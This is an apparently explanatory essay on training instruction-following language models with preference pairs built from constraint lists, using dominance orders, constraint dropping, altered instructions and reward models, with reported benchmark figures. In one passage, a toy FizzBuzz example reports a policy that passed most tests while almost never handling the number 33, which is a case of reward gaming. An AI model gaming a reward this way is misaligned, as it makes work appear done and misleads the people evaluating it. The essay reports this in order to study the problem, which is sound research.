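Take the three hard constraints of the full cat instruction in the order title, length, commas. A response's results form a pattern such as (1, 1, 0), for a poem that satisfies the first two and has commas. One response *dominates* another if it satisfies every constraint that the other satisfies and at least one more. With $c_{ik} = 1$ when response $y_i$ satisfies constraint $k$ and 0 otherwise,

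$$y_i \text{ dominates } y_j \iff c_{ik} \ge c_{jk} \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } c_{ik} > c_{jk} \text{ for at least one } k.$$

Dropping "no commas" from the instruction should produce this relation. If the model follows both instructions, the poem for the full instruction has the pattern (1, 1, 1) and the poem for the shortened one has (1, 1, 0).

The definition lets responses tie on individual constraints, which allows many more comparisons. In a training run that rewarded both correctness and length, *GPDPO* (2026) counted 52,421 comparisons under dominance, but only 6,374 when the better response had to win on both rewards.

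Dominance is a *partial order*. No response dominates itself, and if one poem dominates a second, which dominates a third, the first also dominates the third. Some pairs are *incomparable* because each poem satisfies a constraint that the other violates. An example is a titled poem of proper length that contains commas, (1, 1, 0), and an untitled, overlong poem without commas, (0, 0, 1).

Incomparable pairs become common as constraints accumulate. With $n$ constraints there are $2^n$ patterns. In a dominance pair, each constraint has three possibilities: both responses satisfy it, neither does, or only the better one does. That makes $3^n$ combinations, minus the $2^n$ in which the two patterns are identical. Three constraints therefore give 8 patterns and 28 pairs of different patterns, of which dominance orders 27 − 8 = 19 and leaves 9 incomparable. Counting the satisfied constraints orders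 more pairs:

| Constraints | Patterns | Pairs | Ordered by dominance | Ordered by counting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 22 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 211 | 386 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 431,910 |

These figures weight every pattern equally, although some patterns are more common than others in real responses. They still show how much of an ordering by counting can come from something other than dominance.

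Counting satisfied constraints assumes that they all matter equally. It ranks (1, 1, 0) above (0, 0, 1) by two to one, but the order flips if the person cares three times as much about commas as about the title or the length. Dominance doesn't need this assumption. A dominating response satisfies every constraint the other does and at least one more, so it has the higher weighted total under any positive weights. For an incomparable pair, some weights favour one response and some favour the other.

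### What counting does to training

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, illustrate the harm with six constraints, A to F. One response satisfies A, B, C and D, and another satisfies D, E and F. The first is chosen because it satisfies more constraints, four to three. But it violates E and F, which the rejected response satisfies, so a model trained on this pair could learn to avoid E and F.

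They fix this by changing the instruction to suit the chosen response. They reverse E and F, for example turning "fewer than 200 words" into "at least 200 words". The chosen response now satisfies all six constraints and the rejected one satisfies only D, so the pair is a dominance pair. On Llama-3.1 8B, the method beat ordinary DPO by 4.6 points on one test of instruction following and 2.5 on another. It also changes the training loss, so the cleaner pairs may not account for all of the gain. The method also depends heavily on the fourth premise, since nobody asked for the reversed constraints.

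*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) keeps the instruction unchanged and trains only on the dominance comparisons. Suppose the model writes three poems with the patterns (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and gives them scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The first poem dominates the third, and the second is incomparable with both. Treating incomparable poems as tied would require $s_1 = s_2$ and $s_2 = s_3$, and therefore $s_1 = s_3$, which erases the one comparison that the constraints settle.

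Their method, POLPO, instead adds up the probabilities of all complete rankings that put the first poem above the third. There are three of them, one for each place the second poem could take. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings, the sum is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}.$$

The second poem's score has dropped out, and what remains is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for the one justified comparison.

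A toy programming task shows how counting passed tests can go wrong. The program has to output "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and 60 tests cover the numbers from 1 to 60. Only 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, a policy rewarded for its share of passed tests passed an average of 98.07% of them but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. The policy trained with POLPO had a 99.28% chance.

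The gains on realistic tasks are smaller. The cleanest comparison, on short Python problems, keeps the training method fixed and changes only how it orders the responses. Ordering by dominance rather than by the share of passed tests raised the rate of fully correct programs from 42.0% to 44.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 67.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model. On instructions with one to five constraints, POLPO satisfied every constraint 61.3% of the time, against 57.1% for a reward based on counting. Plain DPO on dominance pairs reached 61.0%, so most of that gain was possible without the new formula. On a second instruction-following dataset, plain DPO on dominance pairs was no better than counting (89.0% and 89.1%), and POLPO reached 90.1%.

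If none of the sampled responses dominates another, Yamashita and colleagues' method gets no training signal from them, even when all of them violate something.

Dominance also doesn't guarantee that people will agree with the label. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test for judge models, first scores each response by the share of constraints it satisfies. That score can rank one response above another that does better on some constraint, so the benchmark keeps only dominance pairs. A single model writes all the responses to an instruction so that style and writing quality vary less. Annotators then reviewed the pairs, and only 71.2% were accepted by both reviewers.

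The rest were not necessarily wrong, since the reviewers removed anything ambiguous. They removed some pairs because the rejected response was better in some respect unrelated to the constraints, which violates the third premise. They removed others because a yes-or-no check ignores how badly a response breaks a constraint. If one poem exceeds the 12-sentence limit by one sentence and another by thirty, the check treats them as equal on length. The longer poem could even dominate the shorter one by having a title that the shorter one lacks.

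### Conditional and sequential instructions

So far, every constraint has applied to every response, but constraints can also be conditional. For example, an instruction might be "If the cat described below is black, use no commas; otherwise, end with a question", followed by a description of a ginger cat. A poem with commas that ends with a question follows this instruction, while a comma-free poem that ends with a statement doesn't. On a flat list of the two constraints, each poem satisfies one, so the poems are equal by count and incomparable by dominance.

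The constraint on commas needs a third value besides "satisfied" and "violated". *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, scores each rule as pass, fail or not applicable. Once the comma constraint is marked not applicable, the poem that ends with a question dominates the other.

Instructions with ordered steps cause a different problem. In "First give the cat a name, then rhyme every line with it", the second step makes little sense without the first. A poem that never names the cat could still pass a crude check for rhymes, and counting the steps satisfied would then give it half credit.

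Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, address both problems by arranging the constraints in a tree. Each leaf is a constraint with a score of 1 or 0, and each branching point combines the scores below it, $a_1, \dots, a_m$, according to the logic of the instruction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{parallel:}\quad & \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\\
\text{sequential:}\quad & \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda^{f_j} a_j\\
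\text{conditional:}\quad & a_{\text{active}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f_j$ is the number of steps before step $j$ that the response did not fully satisfy, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for those failures. Only the branch that applies counts toward the score of a condition. Branches can contain further branches, so the calculation runs from the leaves up to a single score for the whole response.

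In Ren and colleagues' worked example, the response fails the first step of a three-step sequence, which was to output exactly "READY", but completes the other two. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two later steps count 0.5 each, so the sequence scores (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33. Another part of the instruction sets different constraints depending on an article's topic. The article is about finance, and the response satisfies both finance constraints, so this part scores 1. The response violates a separate constraint on commas, which scores 0. The final score is (0.33 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.44, whereas a plain average of the six constraints that apply would be 0.67.

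They used these scores as the reward for training policies directly, with programs checking the hard constraints and a trained model checking the soft ones. Across six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and six instruction-following tests, 35 of the 36 scores rose. On IFEval, a test with constraints that programs can check, the gains ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B to 25.2 for the smallest model. But any training on instructions with many constraints might help, so the comparisons that remove one part of the method are more informative. For a 7-billion-parameter model they came out as follows:

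| Training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Flat lists of constraints, plain average | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| Structured instructions, plain average | 67.6 | 42.0 |
| Structured instructions, LSRIF score | 71.5 | 47.0 |

Most of the improvement came from training with a plain average on flat lists. Structured instructions made the results worse when the reward was still a plain average and better once the reward followed the structure, as expected if averaging misjudges conditions and sequences. With another 7-billion-parameter model, removing the penalty also lowered the IFEval score, from 79.7 at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 75.0 at $\lambda = 1$.

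LSRIF never contradicts dominance among the constraints that apply, because satisfying one more of them always raises the score. It also orders incomparable pairs, which requires weights, and it takes these from the shape of the tree. In the worked example, removing the commas would raise the score by 0.33, while getting "READY" right would raise it by only 0.22, even with the penalty on the later steps lifted. The comma constraint counts for more because it sits alone at the top of the tree, whether or not the instruction's writer cares more about commas.

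## Pairs made by leaving out or adding constraints

A developer can create a pair of instructions, one stricter than the other, by leaving out some of an instruction's constraints or adding new ones. Some published methods use the resulting preference labels to train a policy directly, while others train a reward model first.

### Repairing one violation at a time

An early method kept the instruction fixed and improved the response in steps. *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,467 requests and gave each one up to five hard constraints, usually three to five. LLaMA2-13B-Chat wrote a first response, and test scripts listed the constraints it violated. GPT-3.5-turbo then repaired the violations one at a time, so a response with three violations had four versions, including the original. The final version was the chosen response in three pairs, each with a different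 earlier version as the rejected response.

He et al. trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. They added a term that rewards the policy for making the final version more probable, because DPO alone can make both versions less probable as long as the gap between them grows.

The labels rely on each repair fixing one constraint and leaving the others alone. The first versions satisfied all of their constraints 6.4% of the time, and the final versions did so only 35.0% of the time. For the constraints that the scripts class as "content", the success rate fell from 77.3% to 68.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore seems to have broken some constraints while repairing others, so a final version can be incomparable with an earlier one.

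Checking the final versions made up for having less data. He and colleagues trained a policy on only the 515 requests whose final version passed every test. It completely followed 48.6% of the instructions in IFEval, compared with 48.2% for a policy trained on all the data, 44.6% for one trained on a random selection of the same size, and 29.9% for the original model.

The method needs a stronger model to do the repairs, and it covers only constraints that a script can test. Li and colleagues still got small gains when they trained newer models on the data in 2026. The average score over four test sets rose from 52.8 to 54.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55.3 to 58.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

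### Dropping constraints

MuSC, by Huang and colleagues, also trains a policy without a reward model, but it needs no stronger model to write the data. The model in training does the work itself:

1. It splits an instruction into its constraints.
2. A script drops about 30% of them at random. It never drops the first one, which usually states the task.
3. The model turns the full list and the reduced list back into two instructions.
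4. It answers both. The response to the full instruction is chosen, and the response to the reduced one is rejected.

Huang and colleagues use only instructions with three to ten constraints, so most pairs of instructions differ by one to three constraints. The model rewrites both the full list and the reduced one, which keeps the wording of the two instructions similar.

Three principles guided the design. *Negativity* means the rejected response should violate part of the instruction. *Consistency* means it should be something the model might write. *Contrastiveness* means the two responses should differ by a moderate amount. Dropping constraints works well for consistency and contrastiveness, because the same model answers two similar instructions. Negativity is less certain, because a response written without a constraint may still satisfy it, leaving the two responses tied.

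Dropping several constraints at once makes complete ties rarer. In the earlier example with one dropped constraint and satisfaction rates of 80% and 30%, 56% of the labels were right and 38% of the pairs were ties. With three such constraints, each satisfied independently of the others, only 5% of pairs are complete ties. In 78%, the chosen response satisfies every dropped constraint that the rejected one does, and at least one more. But another 14% are incomparable because each response satisfies a constraint that the other violates, which can't happen with a single constraint.

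**Token weights.** DPO treats all the words of a response alike, although one comma may be the only thing wrong with a poem. MuSC gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own weight, based on how sure the model is about what comes next. The measure is *entropy*, which is close to zero when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are plausible:

$$H_t(x) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

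where $v$ runs over all tokens the model knows and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. With $A$ for the full instruction and $B$ for the reduced one, the weights are

$$
w_t = \begin{cases} \min\big(2,\; H_t(A)/H_t(B)\big) & \text{in the chosen response},\\ \min\big(2,\; H_t(B)/H_t(A)\big) & \text{in the rejected response}. \end{cases}
$$

Suppose the rejected cat poem has a comma after "The cat sat". Under the full instruction, which bans commas, the model's prediction of the next word has a low entropy of 0.5. The reduced instruction allows more continuations, and the entropy is 1.5. The ratio is 3, which the cap lowers to 2, so training penalizes this comma twice as heavily as it would without weights.

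Huang and colleagues explain that a token with low entropy under $A$ and high entropy under $B$ fits the full instruction, and should therefore get a larger weight if it is in the rejected response. Taken literally, this would most heavily penalize the words that best suit the instruction. The formula makes more sense as a way to find positions where the dropped constraint affects what comes next, because entropy depends on the position and not on the word there. Even so, if the rejected poem had the right word in place of the comma, that word would wrongly get the same double weight.

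The weights seem to protect other abilities. On HumanEval, a programming test, LLaMA-3-8B scored 59.2% before training. Training on the pairs without weights lowered this to 56.7%, while training with weights raised it to 62.2%.

**Results.** Huang and colleagues used 2,000 instructions from the WizardLM dataset to compare MuSC with other self-improvement methods. The CFBench figures below are the percentage of instructions a model followed completely, and FollowBench is a similar test. AlpacaEval 2 uses general requests and measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a reference model's.

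| Training | CFBench, LLaMA-3-8B | FollowBench, LLaMA-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, LLaMA-3-8B | CFBench, Qwen2-7B | FollowBench, Qwen2-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24 | 62.4 | 21.1 | 36 | 59.8 | 15.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 35 | 47.4 | 9.5 |
| Self-Correct | 23 | 60.1 | 6.2 | 28 | 49.5 | 14.5 |
| I-SHEEP | 29 | 63.5 | 20.2 | 41 | 55.5 | 16.5 |
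| Self-Reward | 27 | 60.9 | 19.9 | 37 | 56.5 | 16.0 |
| Self-Reward, finer scoring | 29 | 64.0 | 21.0 | 37 | 58.0 | 17.2 |
| MuSC | 30 | 66.9 | 23.7 | 44 | 62.7 | 20.3 |

MuSC did best in every column, and it did about as well when the model also invented the instructions. Self-Correct, in which a model repairs its own responses, made both models worse, so the repair method probably depends on its stronger teacher.

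In Self-Reward, the model writes several responses to one instruction and scores them itself. Using GPT-4 as the judge instead did not close the gap, and LLaMA-3-8B then reached 26, 64.0 and 18.0 on the three tests. Huang and colleagues argue that several responses to the same instruction are too alike to make useful pairs, however good the judge. But MuSC also uses token weights, so its pairs may not explain the whole gap.

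The gains were larger for models that had never been through preference training. A version of LLaMA-3-8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning on 330,000 examples went from 36.3 to 51.3 on FollowBench. GPT-4o judged the responses in all of these instruction-following tests, and no people rated them.

An appendix compares three ways of making the instruction for the rejected response: dropping constraints, replacing them with their opposites, or replacing them with unrelated ones. Li and colleagues describe MuSC as producing disjoint instructions, but dropping a constraint produces containment. Negating a constraint produces disjointness, and substituting an unrelated one usually produces partial overlap.

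| Change to the constraints | CFBench, LLaMA-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, LLaMA-3-8B | CFBench, Qwen2-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 24 | 21.1 | 36 | 15.5 |
| Drop | 34 | 23.4 | 43 | 19.3 |
| Negate | 28 | 18.9 | 37 | 17.8 |
| Substitute | 28 | 20.5 | 39 | 19.1 |

Negation should produce the fewest ties, since a model that has to use commas will rarely write a poem without any, but it did not do best. Huang and colleagues inspected the responses and found that the altered instructions led to ones too far from the chosen response, which suggests that closeness matters as well as clean labels.

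The share of dropped constraints involves the same trade-off. As it rose from 10% to 50%, the CFBench score went up and then slightly down, while the AlpacaEval 2 score fell considerably. Differences of a few points in the LLaMA figures may not mean much, because dropping constraints scores 34 on CFBench here, but the complete method scores only 30 in the main results on the same instructions.

### Adding constraints one at a time

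Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, use the labels to train a reward model, which then trains a policy. They start with 3,000 plain requests, for each of which GPT-4o writes five constraints. One request was to label a sentence by the emotion it expresses. Its constraints were, in this order:

1. include the word "exuberant"
2. include a character with mixed emotions
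3. use at most 25 words
4. write in the style of a psychological evaluation report
5. write for high school psychology students

The first version of the instruction has only the first constraint, the next has the first two, and so on up to all five. Each version implies the one before it. A model answers every version.

Let $c_k$ be the $k$-th constraint and $o_k$ the response to the version with the first $k$ constraints. Ren and colleagues label $o_k$ as satisfying $c_k$ and $o_{k-1}$ as violating it. In the example, the response written for four constraints becomes a positive example of the report style, and the response written for three becomes a negative one.

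The labels train a classifier, $f(o,c)$, which estimates the probability that response $o$ satisfies constraint $c$. For an instruction with $n$ constraints, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\big(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\big)\Big].$$

If the classifier gives the first response a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.3, the two terms are 0.22 and 0.36, which add up to 0.58. Each response has its own target, 1 or 0, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one score from the other.

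Each of the 14,058 training samples contained a response and one constraint, without the rest of the instruction. The classifier can therefore only learn to recognise features such as the report style, not whether a response answers the request.

Ren and colleagues justify the labels by saying that $o_k$ adheres to $c_k$ more strongly than $o_{k-1}$ does. That would be enough to rank the two responses, but not to label one as satisfying the constraint and the other as violating it. If both satisfy it or both violate it, one of the labels is wrong. With the earlier figures of 80% and 30%, 20% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones would be wrong.

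Constraints that conflict also produce false labels. The list of constraint types GPT-4o could choose from included "contradictory" ones, with the example of a five-character quotation of 1,000 words. A model can hardly satisfy that, but the method would label its response as if it had. Ren and colleagues tried to limit conflicts by letting GPT-4o pick constraints that suited the request or suggest its own.

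**Training the policy.** During reinforcement learning, a program gives each hard constraint a score of 1 or 0, and the classifier gives each soft constraint a probability. The reward is the average:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i.$$

This amounts to counting satisfied constraints, with partial credit for uncertain ones, so it again assumes all constraints matter equally. To preserve other abilities, the training also included 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

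All eight models scored higher on instruction following. Their gains on IFEval ranged from 2.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter model to 21.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Writing quality did not improve much, with changes between −0.5 and +0.4 on WritingBench, which rates longer texts on a ten-point scale.

The cat instruction comes from this paper. Before training, the model mentioned all three hard constraints in its reasoning but then wrote 15 untitled sentences full of commas. After training, it wrote a titled poem of seven sentences without a comma. Programs can check all three constraints, so the example provides little evidence about the implied labels. An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model tests them better because it used only the classifier for scoring. The IFEval score still rose from 61.7 to 67.5, compared with 71.7 with both the classifier and the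 programs.

### What the human check measured

Ren and colleagues compared the order implied by their construction with human rankings. They took 50 groups from the reward model's training data, each with one five-constraint instruction and the five responses to its successive versions. Three computer science students ranked the responses in each group, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

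The agreement was 0.94 by *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. This means that 97% of the pairs were in the same order.

According to the instructions in the appendix, the students had to rank the responses by how many constraints they judged each one to satisfy, "without adding extra assumptions or personal preferences". Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as agreement with "human preference judgments". The result supports the premise that a response written for more constraints satisfies more of them, but it isn't evidence that people would like that response better, because the students weren't ranking overall quality.

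Even for constraint satisfaction, the 97% agreement overstates how reliable the training labels are. Five responses make ten pairs, including easy ones such as the response to one constraint against the response to all five. The training labels come only from the four pairs of neighbouring responses. If all the disagreements were between neighbours, 7.5% of those pairs would be in the wrong order. The students also had to rank every response above or below every other, so a pair they considered tied could still count as agreement. Nobody checked the labels themselves, which record whether a particular response satisfies a particular constraint.

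### How good the resulting reward model is

The trained classifier matched human judgments much less than its training data did. Ren and colleagues tested it on 100 groups of responses that people had ranked, half with four constraints and half with five. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry reward model and with QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model used as a judge. They then used each as the reward for training the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

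| Source of the reward | Tau, 4 constraints | Tau, 5 constraints | Seconds per group (5 constraints) | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | – | – | – | 61.7 | 36 | 41.7 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 65.6 | 40 | 39.4 |
| Classifier | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.3 | 71.7 | 42 | 49.1 |
| QwQ-32B, whole instruction | 0.77 | 0.73 | 35.7 | 69.9 | 45 | 45.8 |
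| QwQ-32B, each constraint | 0.78 | 0.75 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 46 | 51.1 |

A tau of 0.61 means that about four pairs in five are in the right order. The classifier beat the Bradley–Terry model by a small margin with four constraints and a larger one with five. A Bradley–Terry model scores a whole response with one number, which may get harder as constraints are added, while the classifier judges each constraint separately. The policy trained on the Bradley–Terry scores did worse on FollowBench than even the untrained one.

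When QwQ-32B judged each constraint separately, it agreed with people more than Ren and colleagues' reward model did, and the policy trained with its judgments did better on all three tests. Ren and colleagues nonetheless say that their reward model matches QwQ-32B as a judge. The reward model's clear advantage is that it was more than 100 times faster.

Ren and colleagues also had people label the classifier's training data, and trained a second classifier on those labels instead of the implied ones. On the tenth of the data held out for testing, the second classifier was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original. That is a difference of roughly 11 samples out of about 1,400, which could easily be chance.

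The appendix does not specify whether the labels for the held-out part came from people or from the construction. If they came from the construction, the second classifier was marked wrong whenever it was right and the implied label was wrong, so the test underrates human labels. Either way, the human labels recorded whether a response satisfies a constraint. The result suggests that implied labels can replace annotators for that question, but it does not test whether they can replace annotators for judging which of two responses is better.

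### Related work by the same group

*Instructions are all you need* builds on *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same labels, loss and chain of constraints. The earlier paper is about reasoning models, which tend to be worse at following instructions. Ren and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of reasoning. Its average on six reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 32.8 to 34.9, but its FollowBench score fell from 55.1 to 49.4. Training with the constraint rewards then raised the average to 35.3 and the FollowBench score to 52.7, still below the original 55.1.

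*Beyond the Trade-off* also tests rounding the classifier's probabilities to 0 or 1 before using them as rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this lowered the IFEval score from 71.7 to 69.9 and the FollowBench score from 49.1 to 47.1. A policy can learn from how close a response comes to satisfying a constraint, and rounding removes that information.

The group stopped using implied labels in *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), where a frozen copy of the policy judges whether each constraint is satisfied and a second model learns to write instructions that the policy can't yet follow. Starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B model, SEIF scored almost the same as training on implied labels on IFEval (78.6 against 78.9) and CFBench (51 against 52), and higher on FollowBench (59.0 against 57.5). The judge agreed with people on only 73% to 74% of 400 test examples. Since SEIF also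 changes the instructions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but it gives no evidence that implied labels are better than a model judging itself.

SEIF also has a filter that removes contradictory instructions. Without it, the CFBench score fell by 6 points, more than the whole method had gained. Methods that only drop constraints from a consistent instruction don't need such a filter, because dropping them can't create a contradiction.

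### Where the designs differ

The three main designs all start from a list of constraints and assume that one response satisfies more of it than another.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Who checks them when the data is built | What gets the label | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | A weaker model, with repairs by a stronger one | Scripts check the first version | A pair of responses | Policy |
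| Huang and colleagues | The policy | Nobody | A pair of responses | Policy |
| Ren and colleagues | A model without a stronger teacher | Nobody, for soft constraints | One response and one constraint | Reward model, then policy |

A label on a pair covers every difference between the two responses, including length. A label on a single constraint is narrower, but a classifier can still use length as a clue if responses written for more constraints tend to be longer. Single-constraint labels also don't measure anything outside the constraints, such as whether a poem is any good.

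Developers could combine the designs by using the scripts that find violations for He and colleagues to filter MuSC's pairs. The experiment with the 515 checked requests suggests that this filtering would be worth losing some data. Checking soft constraints would require a model, so developers would again be relying on a judge.

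## Pairs made by altering the instruction

A developer can also change what an instruction requires, rather than adding or removing constraints. A model answers both versions, and the answer to the altered version becomes the rejected response for the original. This label is right only if that answer responds badly to the original, which depends on how the two instructions differ.

### Self-Taught Evaluators

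Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used altered instructions to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before picking a response. They took 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat and processed them in four steps:

1. A model answers the question. This answer is the chosen response.
2. The same model reads the question and the answer, then writes a new instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical". It also writes a good answer to the new instruction, which becomes the rejected response.
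3. A judge compares the two responses up to 15 times. If any verdict matches the label, one matching verdict goes into the training data with its reasoning. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues discard the pair.
4. Training on these verdicts produces a better judge, which repeats step 3.

Five rounds of training on altered instructions raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 75.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 pairs with a known better response. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations. After one round, the model scored 85.6 with the human labels and 83.9 with altered instructions. With further rounds, altered instructions gave the higher score, because training on the human labels never got past 87.0.

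The judge's agreement with human verdicts improved less, rising from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2.

Asking a model for a bad answer to the original question is simpler, but it gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, against 83.8 for altering the instruction. Bad answers written on request may have flaws that are too easy to spot. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model for images and text, warns of a similar problem with pairs made by inserting errors into good responses. It cites several studies in which reward models trained on such pairs generalised poorly because they learned to recognise the editing.

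In Wang and colleagues' method, the rejected response is a real answer to a related instruction. But it comes from a much longer prompt than the plain request used for the chosen response, so a judge could still learn to tell the two apart by style.

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) reused Wang and colleagues' response pairs and added about 4,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. They trained the judge to write a plan for evaluating the responses and then carry it out. This training raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's RewardBench score from 84.0 to 93.9.

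They also built a test of 205 pairs in which one response satisfies all of an instruction's constraints and the other doesn't. The same model wrote both responses, so their style offers little clue to which is better. A judge has to pick the right response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Wang and colleagues' judge scored 46.8%, barely more than the 44.4% that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored without such training. The judge that planned its evaluations scored 56.6%. Training on altered instructions therefore seems to have taught the earlier judge to notice when a response answers the wrong question, but not to check constraints one by one.

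In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on the same kinds of pairs with reinforcement learning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 85.4 to 93.3 on RewardBench and from 52.2% to 69.3% on the constraint test. On 10,200 pairs ranked by users of the website Chatbot Arena, it rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, so learning to predict the implied labels added almost nothing to the large model's ability to predict what people prefer. An 8-billion-parameter judge gained more on the Chatbot Arena pairs, rising from 56.4% to 60.3%.

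### When the altered instruction is too close

"Highly relevant but not semantically identical" rules out equivalent instructions but allows every other relation. Suppose the original instruction is "write a cat poem of fewer than 13 sentences". Four possible alterations show what can happen:

| Altered instruction | Is a good answer to it bad for the original? |
|---|---|
| "Write a haiku about a cat" | Never, because every cat haiku is a cat poem of fewer than 13 sentences |
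| "Write a cat poem with no commas" | Only if the poem has 13 sentences or more |
| "Write a dog poem of fewer than 13 sentences" | Usually, but a poem about a cat and a dog satisfies both |
| "Write a cat poem of more than 20 sentences" | Always |

The worst case is an altered instruction that implies the original, as when a request for a poem becomes a request for a haiku. Wang and colleagues prompt the model for an answer that is good for the new instruction and bad for the original, but a good haiku is also a good poem. The model therefore has to fail one half of the prompt. If it writes a good haiku, the judge is trained to rate an acceptable poem as bad.

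Step 3 removes some of these pairs, but it is a weak filter. Suppose a label is wrong, and the judge has a 10% chance of agreeing with it on each attempt. The chance of at least one agreement in 15 independent attempts is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or 79%. The pair would usually survive, and the training data would include an argument for the wrong verdict.

A year earlier, Zeng, Yu and colleagues had used altered instructions to build a test for judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). For each instruction, they searched the same dataset for the most similar one below a similarity threshold. The preferred response was a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and the rejected response was an answer to the similar one, usually from a stronger model. They warn that the rejected response may also be correct for the original if the two instructions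 are too close, so they checked every pair themselves and corrected or removed the bad ones.

Zeng and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that misled ChatGPT, and these were also hard for GPT-4. With a plain prompt, it chose correctly in only 64.2% of the 134 pairs, compared with 93.5% of ordinary pairs. A polished answer to a slightly different question can fool a judge, which makes such pairs useful for training if the labels are right. But checking each pair by hand gives up the main advantage of implied labels.

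### Altering one constraint in four ways

Cross-Relational Preference Learning (CRPL), which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, controls the relation between the two instructions and checks every response with a program. DeepSeek v3.1, a large language model, first extracts the hard constraints from an instruction. It then alters one constraint at a time, aiming for a particular relation between the sets of responses that satisfy the original and altered instructions. The altered instruction can be stricter or looser than the original, or the two sets can overlap partly or not at all.

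Li and colleagues' prompts define each relation and give numerical examples. To make an instruction stricter, "at least 2" can become "at least 5". For partial overlap, "at least 5" can become "between 3 and 7". Some constraints, such as "reply in English", have no number to adjust. DeepSeek can make this one stricter by adding "and use only lowercase letters", but for partial overlap it must report that no suitable alteration exists. The overlapping pairs therefore come mostly from constraints with an adjustable range, such as limits on length.

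A model then answers both instructions, and programs sort the responses by which instruction they satisfy. Li and colleagues require the rejected response to satisfy only the other instruction. For the limit of fewer than 13 sentences, this rule gives eight kinds of pair. In the table, "9 over 16" means that a 9-sentence poem is the chosen response and a 16-sentence poem is the rejected one.

| Altered limit | Relation to "fewer than 13" | Pairs stored with the original | Pairs stored with the altered instruction |
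|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 | Stricter | None | 6 over 10 |
| Fewer than 20 | Looser | 9 over 16 | None |
| 8 to 20 | Partial overlap | 5 over 16, 10 over 16 | 16 over 5, 10 over 5 |
| More than 20 | Disjoint | 9 over 25 | 25 over 9 |

The shorter poem is preferred in both containment rows. This is unavoidable with a maximum length, because a poem that satisfies the looser limit but violates the stricter one must be longer than a poem that satisfies both. A model trained only on these two rows could do well by always preferring the shorter poem, regardless of the limit.

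The disjoint row removes this shortcut. The same two poems appear twice with opposite labels, and only the instruction differs. A model that always prefers short poems gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it has to use the instruction to get both right. Partial overlap has the same effect with 5 and 16 sentences. These mirrored pairs also let us hold the response fixed and compare the instructions, which is the idea behind a method called IOPO.

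Partially overlapping instructions can share a correct response, which disjoint instructions can't. The 10-sentence poem satisfies both limits and is the chosen response under both. Such pairs teach the model that one response can be right for two different instructions, so that it doesn't simply learn to move as far as possible from the rejected response. When Li and colleagues removed any one of the four overlapping kinds of pair in a separate experiment, the IFEval score fell from 81.3 to between 77.1 and 79.2.

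### One checking program per constraint

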